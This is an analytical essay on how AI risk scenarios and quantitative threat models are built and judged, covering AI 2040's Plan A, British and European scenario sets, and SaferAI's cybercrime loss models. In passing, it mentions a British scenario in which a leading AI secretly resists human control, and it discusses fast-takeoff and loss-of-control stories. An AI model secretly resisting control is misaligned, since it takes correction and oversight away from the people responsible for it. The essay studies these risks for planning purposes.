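The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano once guessed at several reasons why there were so few concrete accounts of AI catastrophe. People may write something more abstract because anything concrete is almost certain to be wrong. A reader with the right background will notice a mistake, and others may use it to discredit the writer's whole view. Writing a good story is also slow and difficult, and it isn't clear what anyone will do with it. Finally, many of the people most interested in the subject expected AI to improve so quickly that there seemed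 to be little to describe. *AI 2027* has since shown that it is possible to write a long story about a fast takeoff.

Christiano still thought such stories were somewhat useful as a public good, because they can help people with many different views, including sceptics. A concrete story shows how a set of guesses fits together and leads to an outcome. A sceptic can then name the event they don't believe, which is hard to do with a claim like "AI may escape human control".

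Calling detailed scenarios a public good also helps explain why they are rare. The writer does the work and suffers the embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The AI Futures Project, for example, said in its *AI 2040* announcement that its second big scenario had taken up most of its time for a year.

### Scenario scrutiny

A writer can also use a story to test a policy. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends taking a proposal and trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. The group gives examples of the faults this can reveal:

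| Fault | Proposal | Problem in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Empty appeal | Let democracies develop advanced AI together | The proposer can't describe what anyone would do |
| Bad analogy | Retrain workers, as after earlier automation | AI can do the new jobs as well |
| Unexamined goal | Beat China to human-level AI | Nobody has decided how to use the lead |
| Ignored incentives | Sign an international safety agreement | Countries look for ways to break it |
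| Inconsistency | Have the US and China agree to pause | The technology for checking compliance isn't ready |
| Missing the main problem | Make AI companies liable for harm | A race is over before liability can affect it |

Whether liability looks useful depends heavily on the story. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company isn't sure that its best AI is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability would do little to help in that situation. But the AI Futures Project accepts that it might work if the main danger is malicious use, because courts would still exist afterwards and could make the company pay. So a policy that fails in one story may still be a good one if that story is unlikely.

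Passing the test isn't strong evidence for a policy either. The group treats it as a minimum standard, like requiring a construction firm to submit a blueprint with its bid. A writer who tests their own policy also chooses the story, so the test would be harder if someone who doubted the policy wrote the story.

One reader objected that the equilibrium question doesn't help when leaders act on ego or whim. The group had acknowledged in a footnote that people don't always act in their own interests, but said that a scenario should explain why when they don't. This rule is sensible, but a lazy writer could use it to justify almost any event, for instance by saying that a president felt insulted.

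The AI Futures Project admits four costs:

- **Arguments about specifics.** Readers can't tell which details the writer is confident about or which are load-bearing. It would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability" in the middle of a story.
- **Length.** A busy policymaker can read a list of principles much faster.
- **Illusory confidence.** Writers may become surer of their views while remaining confused about parts they skipped over.
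- **Anchoring on one future.** Even the writer's best guess may be unlikely, so a policy should also work in other plausible worlds.

To address these problems, it suggests footnotes, a short list of the main ideas, outside reviewers and more than one scenario. It argues that writing a scenario still reduces confusion more than abstract argument does. That is plausible when the confusion is a contradiction in the order of events, but the experiments on vivid detail give reason to doubt it when the confusion is about probabilities.

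The group's best example comes from planning its second scenario, which changed what it thought governments should do now. In the story, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Then it realised that each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist yet. It went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines.

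Someone could have noticed this without a story, since arms control negotiators have always worried about cheating. The timeline adds a deadline, because if a president wants an agreement in 2029 and the equipment takes two years to develop, work has to begin in 2027. But the recommendation doesn't depend on that exact date or on most of the other events in the story. Rivals who distrust each other will need verification in nearly any future where they agree to slow down. A writer who discovers something like this can present it to a busy official in one sentence and leave out the story.

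### AI 2040: Plan A

The finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) covered it that day. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China slow AI development under an agreement that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the scenario's main premise that America makes only good choices while every other country follows its own incentives, including any to thwart America. In the scenario, inspectors find an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, and the two countries move them to data centres that both can audit. A secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress. How long the slowdown can safely last therefore depends on the 98.5% estimate. If inspectors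 missed 3% of the chips, a secret project would have twice as many and the safe period would be shorter.

The premise weakens the test for the United States, the country that matters most, because the story can show whether the plan would work if the American government adopted it, but not whether any American government would. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the government never simply takes over the AI companies in any of the possibilities considered, despite strong political reasons to do so. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the writers put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen. Neither number shows that the plan is bad, since all the alternatives could be worse.

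Outsiders have found more specific faults. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the agreement in Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing, rising about 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster than the one it had prevented.

Kokotajlo recognises this danger, and one of his principles is that progress under the agreement should be reversible. He wants the new data centres destroyed if the agreement breaks down. But his group's own question about incentives applies here, because each country would most want to keep its computers at that point. The plan needs a way to destroy the data centres that doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation. Forethought could make this objection because Plan A, unlike a proposal to "slow AI down", gives figures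 for computing power that Forethought could use in its calculations.

Readers should take some details of Plan A much more seriously than others. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review on LessWrong, calls the narrative halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty. In a comment on the Alignment Forum page for *AI 2040*, one of the writers said they had sketched concrete solutions to some philosophical problems, although in practice people should mostly leave those problems to the AIs. The date in the title is partly illustrative too. In the story, the AIs begin moving to superintelligence soon after people hand over some powers to them in 2040, but Astral Codex Ten says this is "just for narrative flow" and that they should have until 2100 if they need it. Putting another year in the title was risky after the confusion over the title of *AI 2027*.

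At least one important part of the plan changed quickly. By the end of July, Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This changed the order of the main steps, so an official who followed the original scenario as instructions would have started with the wrong one.

### Britain's five scenarios

Planners who don't want to rely on one story can write several. Britain's Government Office for Science made its first set of AI scenarios quickly, for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its team chose five factors that were important and hard to predict, and described a low and a high outcome for each. This gave 32 combinations. The team removed the ones that didn't make sense, which left 13, and experts chose the five they found most diverse and informative.

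The Government Office for Science used the same method for the 2026 set, but separated job losses from AI adoption because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs. That made six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each. "Slow Burn" has 1 for capability and 4 for security. "Take-Off" has 5 for capability, and its security score is 1 because its leading AI secretly resists human control.

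The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) includes no new British government policy in any of its scenarios, so officials can add a policy to each one and see what changes. If a scenario already included a successful law against deepfakes, nobody could use it to judge whether Britain needed one. But leaving out new policy probably makes the scenarios bleaker than what will happen, and the report concedes that it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

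The Government Office for Science published that first set in April 2025 and replaced it less than 14 months later, on 15 June 2026. By then, investment and adoption had grown, and China had become a stronger competitor. The length of software task that AI could complete with about a 50% success rate had also risen, from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The scenario "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because the writers no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively.

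The original list of uncertainties lasted much better than the stories. The office found that the list still covered the main questions and changed it only slightly, but rewrote every story from scratch. Some of the new details may not last long either. In "Slow Burn", AI is still limited at producing new insights in 2030, which already looks doubtful because AI helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems in 2026.

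### The Centre for Future Generations' set

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method in *Advanced AI*. They started with 25 factors and kept the nine that mattered most for decisions and overlapped least. Each could be true or false, which gave 2⁹, or 512, combinations. They filtered these down to about ten main narratives. The centre's *The future of AI* presents them as five scenarios with two endings each, and lists the assumptions behind each scenario.

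The two sets differ mainly in detail and in what governments do. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios as dated stories with invented companies, while the British ones describe 2030 topic by topic. Governments in the think tank's stories pass laws and may sign a treaty. The stories are better for studying how one event could lead to another, but worse for testing a policy they already contain. The think tank also defined its factors more clearly. For example, a "clear front-runner" must be at least a year ahead of its competitors, so a reader can later check whether one exists.

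The team left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered those futures unlikely. This is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for planning, but it means the share of scenarios that end badly is not an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is.

### The dispute over probabilities

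Neither organisation gives the likelihood of its scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations considered doing so but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. Partnership on AI took a similar view in *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026). It planned a workshop in which union leaders, companies and civil society groups would work backwards from a slow and a fast version of 2030, so that they could discuss a concrete future rather than debate probabilities in the abstract.

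Climate researchers had this argument over emissions scenarios. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, based on four storylines, and gave none of them a probability. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a risk is. He argued that if experts didn't supply them, people who know less would make their own guesses.

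Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on human choices and that nobody can measure their frequency the way they can in repeated experiments. They thought subjective probabilities would make expert opinion look more solid than it was.

Both arguments apply to AI. When Britain's health department adapted the Government Office for Science's scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and kept only the three in which AI is most capable. It had good practical reasons, but for planning purposes it gave the other two no weight. Schneider had warned that users would make this kind of judgement even if the scenarios came without probabilities. On the other hand, it would be odd to give British ministers a probability that Britain will pass a law when they are the ones deciding whether to pass it.

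Granger Morgan and David Keith questioned the storylines themselves in 2008. They worried that detail distorts judgement in the ways described earlier. They also thought it made little sense to ask for the probability of a single exact path, because that probability is practically zero. They preferred to assign probabilities to ranges of important quantities, such as total emissions.

This is the best approach for AI too. The British scenarios fall into three groups, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Experts could give probabilities to these groups, which are mutually exclusive, and none to the detailed narratives. The experts would have to state their policy assumptions, so that readers didn't mistake a government's choice for a fact about technology.

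Without such probabilities, a reader's decision can depend on how the writers divided up the future rather than on evidence about AI. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and prevents £4 billion of damage if AI takes off, but does nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of takeoff is above 25%. A reader who gives the five British scenarios equal weight will put the chance of takeoff at 20% and reject the safeguard, while one who gives the three groups equal weight will put it at 33% and buy the safeguard.

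### Matching the form to the purpose

Writers need the most restraint when they are trying to persuade, because a vivid story can convince people of more than the evidence supports. But if they make only a general claim, readers may dismiss the danger because they can't imagine how it would happen. It is best to make the general claim first and then give a story as one example.

| Purpose | Form | What to add |
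|---|---|---|
| Persuade people that a danger deserves attention | A general claim, with one story as an example | The reasons for expecting the same outcome by other routes |
| Test a policy | One detailed story | A second story by someone who doubts the policy |
| Plan for surprise | Several contrasting sketches that leave out the planner's own future policies | The changes that would make the plan work in each |
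| Set priorities | A few broad outcomes that exclude one another | A probability for each, and how much harm each option would prevent |

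## Dividing a threat model into steps

To compare defences, an assessor needs numbers, and getting them means breaking a threat model into parts that people can estimate. A ransomware attack, for example, can be modelled as one event with one probability, or as a chain of ten steps, each with its own probability. A finer division shows more clearly where a defence would help, but each extra step needs another estimate, often from experts with very little data. Splitting a step usually makes sense only if there is separate evidence about its parts, or if knowing more about them could change the choice of defence.

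### Three questions and two kinds of tree

In 1981, the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Touzet and colleagues apply the same definition to AI. An assessor should keep the three answers separate, because different risks can have the same average loss. Four attacks a year that cost $5 million each and one attack a century that costs $2 billion both average $20 million a year. A large company could budget for the small attacks, but the big one might bankrupt it.

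Engineers often work out what can happen by drawing a tree. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. For a hospital to permanently lose its patient records, for example, attackers must get in and the backups must fail. The attackers could get in with a stolen password or through an unpatched software flaw. The tree joins causes with "and" when all are necessary, and with "or" when any one is enough. Better backups would help however the attackers got in, because both routes to the harm require the backups to fail. An event tree starts with a first event, such as an employee opening a malicious email, and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard could work or fail.

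According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first large-scale use of both methods was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study divided a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. This approach works best when people can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Listing them is harder for general-purpose AI than for a reactor, and the experiments with pruned fault trees showed how easily people overlook a missing branch.

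### Choosing nine scenarios from 560

In December 2025, the AI risk group SaferAI published a method that adapts these tools to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that people can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each quantity.
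5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had AI that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that draws values from the experts' ranges.

A scenario consists of an actor, a target and a type of attack. For cybercrime, SaferAI used seven types of attack, official lists of critical sectors, and five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Combining these gives about 560 possible scenarios. SaferAI removed the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured attacks that had often happened before and that AI seemed likely to help with.

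That left nine scenarios, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers in detail. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Two pairs of scenarios have the same attacker and method but targets of different sizes, to test whether AI would let attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

Favouring common attacks gives the assessor past data to start from, but it leaves out new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues cite the example of an AI agent that uses AI worms to attack self-driving vehicles. They thought such attacks would be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months, which was a reasonable assumption for a one-year model. Someone who reuses the nine scenarios for 2028 would need to recheck that assumption.

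Each scenario has four quantities: the number of attackers, yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success, and the damage per success. The group breaks the chance of success into the most parts, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics.

Estimating each step takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and then do it again after a group discussion. One more step would have added 90 estimates (five levels, nine experts and two rounds). For the other scenarios, SaferAI used a language model playing five cybersecurity experts.

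### A cybercrime loss calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how the four quantities combine:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 80 |
| Attempts per group each year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage from each success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected successes each year | 4 | 14.4 |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $72 million |

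The expected loss is 3.6 times as high with AI (1.6 × 1.5 × 1.5), although none of the quantities doubles. An assessor who looked only at the success rate would expect losses to rise by 50%.

Dividing the loss into these four parts is useful because people can act on each part separately. The loss with AI would be $45 million if police kept the number of groups at 50, and $48 million if better defences kept the success rate at 2%. The two measures would prevent about the same amount of damage, so the choice between them should depend mostly on cost.

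The calculation gives an average, so it doesn't show how bad a single year could be. SaferAI's method has a related weakness, because the experts' ranges cover their uncertainty about the average but not how much individual attacks vary. Murray and colleagues say this probably underestimates the risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling extreme cases separately.

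### Where to stop splitting

To better understand the 3% success rate, an assessor could split the attack into four steps: getting into the network, gaining wider access, copying the data and making the victim pay. If each step has about a 42% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is about 3%.

Murray and colleagues give several reasons to split a threat model into steps. Experts find a narrow question easier to answer than one that covers many factors. Splitting also shows which step holds attackers back most and where more research would reduce uncertainty. Most AI tests measure a narrow skill, so they are easier to match to a narrow step.

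They also see reasons to stop splitting steps. An expert may have a good idea of how often state hackers get into a network without being able to list all the methods they use. Splitting that step means choosing particular methods, and the model will miss some. Experts may also imagine different methods at each step, so the combined result might not describe any attack that could really happen.

Small errors also build up. If an assessor's estimate for each of the four steps is 10% too high, the overall chance is too high by

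1.1⁴ − 1 = 46%

If all four estimates are 10% too high, the success rate goes from 3% to 4.4%, and the expected loss from $72 million to $105 million. The error in any one step would be hard to notice, such as an estimate of 46% instead of 42%. If two estimates were 10% too high and the other two 10% too low, the result would be only 2% too low. But someone who overrates attackers at one step will probably overrate them at the next, so the errors are unlikely to cancel out like this.

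Multiplying four estimates that are each 11% too high gives a result about 50% too high. As a rough standard, an assessor who expects a single estimate of a step to be off by 50% should split the step into four parts only if they expect to be off by less than 11% on each part. This assumes the errors all go the same way.

SaferAI uses these rules to decide when to stop:

- Stop when an expert can estimate the step and it covers all the ways AI could help with it.
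- Leave out anything that the attack could succeed without.
- Don't count the same obstacle twice.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path.
- Keep a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how.
- Keep a step whole if it nearly always succeeds, because its parts can't change the result much.
- Keep a step whole if nobody knows how the attacker would do it, as is common with states.

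The rule about existing data is probably the most useful, but it has a drawback. Suppose records show that 2% of attempts succeed without AI. That figure is better than any product of guesses, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI made one part of the attack easier. To estimate that, an assessor can split the step into parts whose probabilities must multiply to 2%. With four equally likely parts, each has about a 38% chance of success. If AI raises one of them to 56%, the overall chance rises to about 3%. The estimate for that part may still be wrong, but the starting point matches the records.

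All of SaferAI's rules are about getting good estimates or saving effort. The earlier test for including a detail also applies here, so a step should stay whole if knowing how it happens wouldn't change anything the reader might do.

The group may also have split the wrong quantity most finely. The nine experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success at each step, partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human figures for the overall increase in risk were more than ten times the simulated ones. Dividing the attack into more steps would have done little to reduce these differences. Splitting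 the number of attackers, for example into existing criminals and newcomers, might have helped more.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions. Publishing them is still worthwhile because other experts can see which ones they disagree with.

### Three false estimates out of twelve

SaferAI also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. It gave a cybersecurity expert a scenario with 12 probabilities, after secretly changing three of them and the written reasons for those three. Murray and colleagues report that he objected to all three.

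| Step | Original estimate | False estimate | Expert's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
| Gaining wider access | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for attackers |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the review process works as planned, at least for cyber risks, but one expert and three changes are too little evidence for that conclusion. The expert also knew that some of the numbers might be false, which an ordinary reviewer would have no reason to suspect.

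The bigger problem is that they don't report how he reacted to the other nine estimates. If he objected only to the three false ones, the result is impressive, because someone choosing three of the 12 at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of picking exactly those. But if he objected to six estimates, a random choice of six would include all three false ones about 1 time in 11.

The false estimates also differed from the originals by 20 to 65 percentage points. The test is some evidence that a specialist can spot an error that large, but not that he would notice the change from 42% to 46% in the earlier example. Four errors of that size are enough to make the total 46% too high. A better test would use several reviewers who had no warning, include small errors as well as large ones, and count objections to genuine estimates.

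### Doubts about detailed models

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop where 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed how to model AI risks. Some of the paper's authors developed SaferAI's method, so some of the doubts in the paper are about their own work.

Participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed models. Victims and companies often don't report incidents, and the reports that exist rarely show what part AI played. A detailed model based on so little evidence can look accurate even though its results depend heavily on a few poorly supported assumptions.

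SaferAI's own results may include an example. In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models estimated a lower risk with the AI of 2025 than without AI. The simulated experts judged that AI tools of that time might hinder attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. Several small reductions multiplied into a large one. AI may have slowed some spies down in 2025, but this result isn't a good reason to believe it did.

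Adding steps also makes it harder to account for dependence between the quantities. A model with n quantities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified. For instance, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But estimating 45 relationships from a few incidents could add more uncertainty than it removes, which is a good argument for having fewer steps.

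Workshop participants also thought that many current models give only a lower bound on the total risk, because nine scenarios can't include every way that AI might help criminals. A lower bound can be enough to justify action. If society will tolerate $50 million a year in losses and the scenarios already add up to $72 million, the risk is too high even without counting the missing scenarios. But a total of $30 million wouldn't show that the risk is acceptable.

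The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. If the scenarios cover 80% of the true risk but the estimates are 46% too high, the total will be about 17% above the true figure. An assessor should call a result a lower bound only after choosing cautiously low numbers for each step.

Participants increasingly agreed that the field will need several models, partly because different decisions need different models. Deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous to release calls for cautious, high estimates of the risk, while choosing between two defences may require only a rough idea of which would help more. Comparing models built on different assumptions also shows which assumptions matter. Weather forecasters already combine models, which makes their forecasts better calibrated.

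Suppose three models give yearly losses of $40 million, $72 million and $150 million, but in all of them backups prevent more damage than email filters. An organisation can buy the backups without knowing which total is right. This works less well if the models all omit the same threat, such as phone fraud, because none of them will then show that staff training might be a better purchase. Having different people choose both the scenarios and the numbers for each model would help.

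### Bayesian networks

In January, some of the same researchers had proposed a different approach. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) suggest using Bayesian networks to judge whether AI has raised a cyber risk to an unacceptable level. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain, such as the quality of AI-written malware, and arrows show what influences what. Each possible state of a point has a probability that depends on the states of the points influencing it. When new evidence changes one probability, the network updates the others.

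SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network to combine its estimates, but a deliberately simple one in which the chance of each step depends only on the step before and the AI's test score. The main difference is that SaferAI follows particular attacks from start to finish, while Jackson and colleagues want to include the wider conditions that affect many attacks, such as attackers' behaviour and the strength of defences.

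A network is most useful when one cause affects several quantities. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't measure how the number of attackers depends on the chance of success, although more people would probably attack if success became more likely. This can make a large difference. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities:

- AI is very useful to criminals, so 110 groups attack and 5% of attempts succeed.
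- AI is not much use to them, so 50 groups attack and 1% of attempts succeed.

The averages are 80 groups and a 3% chance of success per attempt, the same as in the earlier example. But with six attempts per group and $5 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $165 million if AI is useful and $15 million if it isn't. The average of those two losses is $90 million, 25% more than the $72 million from multiplying the averages.

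A Bayesian network would have one node for how useful AI is to criminals, with arrows to the number of groups and to the success rate. If reports later showed that 5% of attempts were succeeding, updating the network would also raise the estimated number of groups. In a chain of independent estimates, that number would stay at 80 until somebody changed it.

But networks quickly become hard to fill in. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes. With ten causes, it needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly show attackers leading companies to improve their defences and then changing their own methods in response.

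Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks can give meaningful results even when data are scarce, citing their use in studying rare accidents such as ship collisions. This is a fair reason to use networks to organise expert opinion, but the networks don't make those opinions more accurate, and with few data the results will mostly repeat them. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies' reports, an important source for these models, may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for the companies' products.

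The paper expects people to start with small or medium-sized networks that answer a few narrow questions. An assessor could start with even less: a simple chain and only the one or two shared causes that seem most important. In the example above, a single shared cause accounts for the whole $18 million difference.

### What laws and company frameworks require

An assessor who works for an AI company may also have to satisfy a regulator. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it commit to developing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and then to modelling and estimating that risk. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories will often have to use methods that are at least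 "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

The code doesn't define the state of the art in risk modelling, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on it. A company could therefore argue that a short written scenario is enough, while a regulator could expect something like SaferAI's models. The framework document itself needs only a "high-level description" of how the company assesses and reduces risks, according to METR (2025). METR's template for these documents includes example scenarios, but the code doesn't prescribe the wording, so companies can change it.

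California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is more specific about the size of the harm. According to the workshop paper, the law requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish assessments of catastrophic risks, meaning those that could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

An average yearly loss is the wrong figure for a test like this. The $72 million in the cybercrime example comes from about 14 attacks that each do $5 million of damage, far less than $1 billion. An assessor would have to model a rare attack that does 200 times as much damage, which probably has different targets and steps.

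AI companies' own frameworks are mostly less detailed than SaferAI's scenarios. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues compared the levels of hacking ability at which the companies said they would need stronger safeguards. They used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google's, among others, and the companies may have changed the wording since.

| Company | Ability that would require stronger safeguards | Number given |
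|---|---|---|
| Google | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate their use | None |
| Meta | Finding and exploiting flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them | Flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find |
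| Magic | Making it much cheaper for experts to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure | Costs at least ten times lower |

Jackson and colleagues criticise the frameworks for using words such as "significant" and "meaningful" without defining them, and for often leaving out what the AI's help should be compared with. Some frameworks also don't specify whether the attacker is a beginner or an expert. Amazon's does, giving the example of someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The attacker's skill matters because an AI that turns beginners into competent attackers may do very little for experts.

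A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk for hacking if it let people do key tasks more than twice as fast. OpenAI later removed the figure for unknown reasons.

Other industries have much more precise limits. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI company that published a limit like that would mostly be guessing, because it has nothing like aviation's long record of flights and accidents. The company could still say how skilled the attacker is, what that person could do without AI, and how much faster or cheaper the AI would have to make the attack. A tester could design an experiment from those three details, even without a probability.

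## Writing claims that can be graded later

If a tester can measure a threshold, a reader can check it years later. Most scenarios are hard to check because they mix a claim about what will happen with a guess about how, and add details only to help readers picture it. These are better written as separate layers, each with its own probability and test. A reader can then give credit for the correct layers even if another is wrong.

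### The layered format

A writer can build a scenario in six steps:

1. State the coarse claim, with a date and a probability.
2. Describe the mechanism, and give the probability that it is responsible if the coarse claim comes true.
3. Mark each remaining detail as load-bearing or illustrative.
4. Name some indicators, each with a date, a source and a threshold.
5. Say what action each indicator would change.
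6. Say in advance what would count against each layer, and who will grade it.

The mechanism's probability is conditional on the coarse claim, because a mechanism can't explain an outcome that never happened. If the coarse claim fails, nobody grades the mechanism. A detail should get its own layer if the forecast depends on it and it is in real doubt. Illustrative details get no probability and no grade. Grading the coding-agent prediction in *AI 2027* would not have required a ruling on its "spirit" if the scenario had marked its details in advance.

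Writers are often poor judges of whether their own wording is clear. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist for reviewers, who rate each question from "bad" to "great" depending on how likely people are to dispute the answer. A scenario writer can similarly give a claim to someone who hasn't read the story, describe a few imagined outcomes, and ask whether the claim came true in each.

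### Adding up the layers

The logarithmic score suits this format because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Suppose a writer gives the coarse claim a probability of 0.8, and the mechanism 0.5 if the claim is true. The chance of both is 0.4. With base-2 logarithms, which give the score in bits, a writer who gets both right earns

log₂(0.8) + log₂(0.5) = −0.32 − 1 = −1.32 = log₂(0.4)

The total is the same whether a grader scores the two layers separately or the whole story at once, so forecasters can't improve their score by splitting the same forecast differently. The Brier score doesn't have this property. In its 0-to-1 version, the layers score 0.04 and 0.25, a total of 0.29, but the joint forecast scores 0.36.

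| What happens | Claim | Mechanism | Total | All-or-nothing grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim comes true by this mechanism | −0.32 | −1 | −1.32 | Hit |
| The claim comes true in another way | −0.32 | −1 | −1.32 | Miss |
| The claim is false | −2.32 | Not scored | −2.32 | Miss |

The writer loses one bit on the mechanism whether it proves right or wrong, because they gave it a probability of 0.5. A writer who had given it 0.9 would lose 3.3 bits if it proved wrong, but would still score −0.32 for the claim. Under all-or-nothing grading, a writer who was wrong only about the mechanism gets the same "miss" as one who was wrong about the danger itself.

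Every extra layer lowers the total score or leaves it unchanged, so comparing a detailed scenario's total with a coarse one's would be unfair. A grader should compare people layer by layer. If a rival gave the same mechanism 0.3, the writer beats the rival by 0.74 bits if the mechanism proves right and loses by 0.49 bits if it doesn't. A rival who said nothing about the mechanism gets no score on that layer.

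One scenario is still very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. Well-calibrated 80% forecasts fail one time in five, and several claims in the same scenario may fail for the same reason.

### Conditional trees

An indicator is worth watching if its result would change what people expect. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such indicators for whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction and then usually named an event, at least 10% likely by an early date such as 2030, that would raise that probability a lot. The interviewees then named events for later dates in the same way, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

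The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules. While writing them, they imagined cases in which a question would resolve "yes" although the thing they cared about hadn't happened, and the reverse. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these forecasts to help choose 13 for longer study. The superforecasters then had about 20 minutes per question, and 11 experts each answered a random few.

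The ranking measured how much each person expected to change their mind. If p is someone's estimate of the final outcome before learning an indicator's result, and r is their estimate afterwards, they expect the new estimate to improve their logarithmic score by

r × log₂(r/p) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − r)/(1 − p))

An indicator's value is the average of this gain over its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives a disaster a 10% chance (the numbers here are invented). An indicator with a 20% chance of appearing would raise that estimate to 30% if it appeared and lower it to 5% if it didn't. The gains are 0.222 and 0.024 bits, so the indicator is worth 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024, or 0.064 bits. Another indicator would raise the estimate to 90% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. It is worth about 0.0025 bits, or about 1/25 as much.

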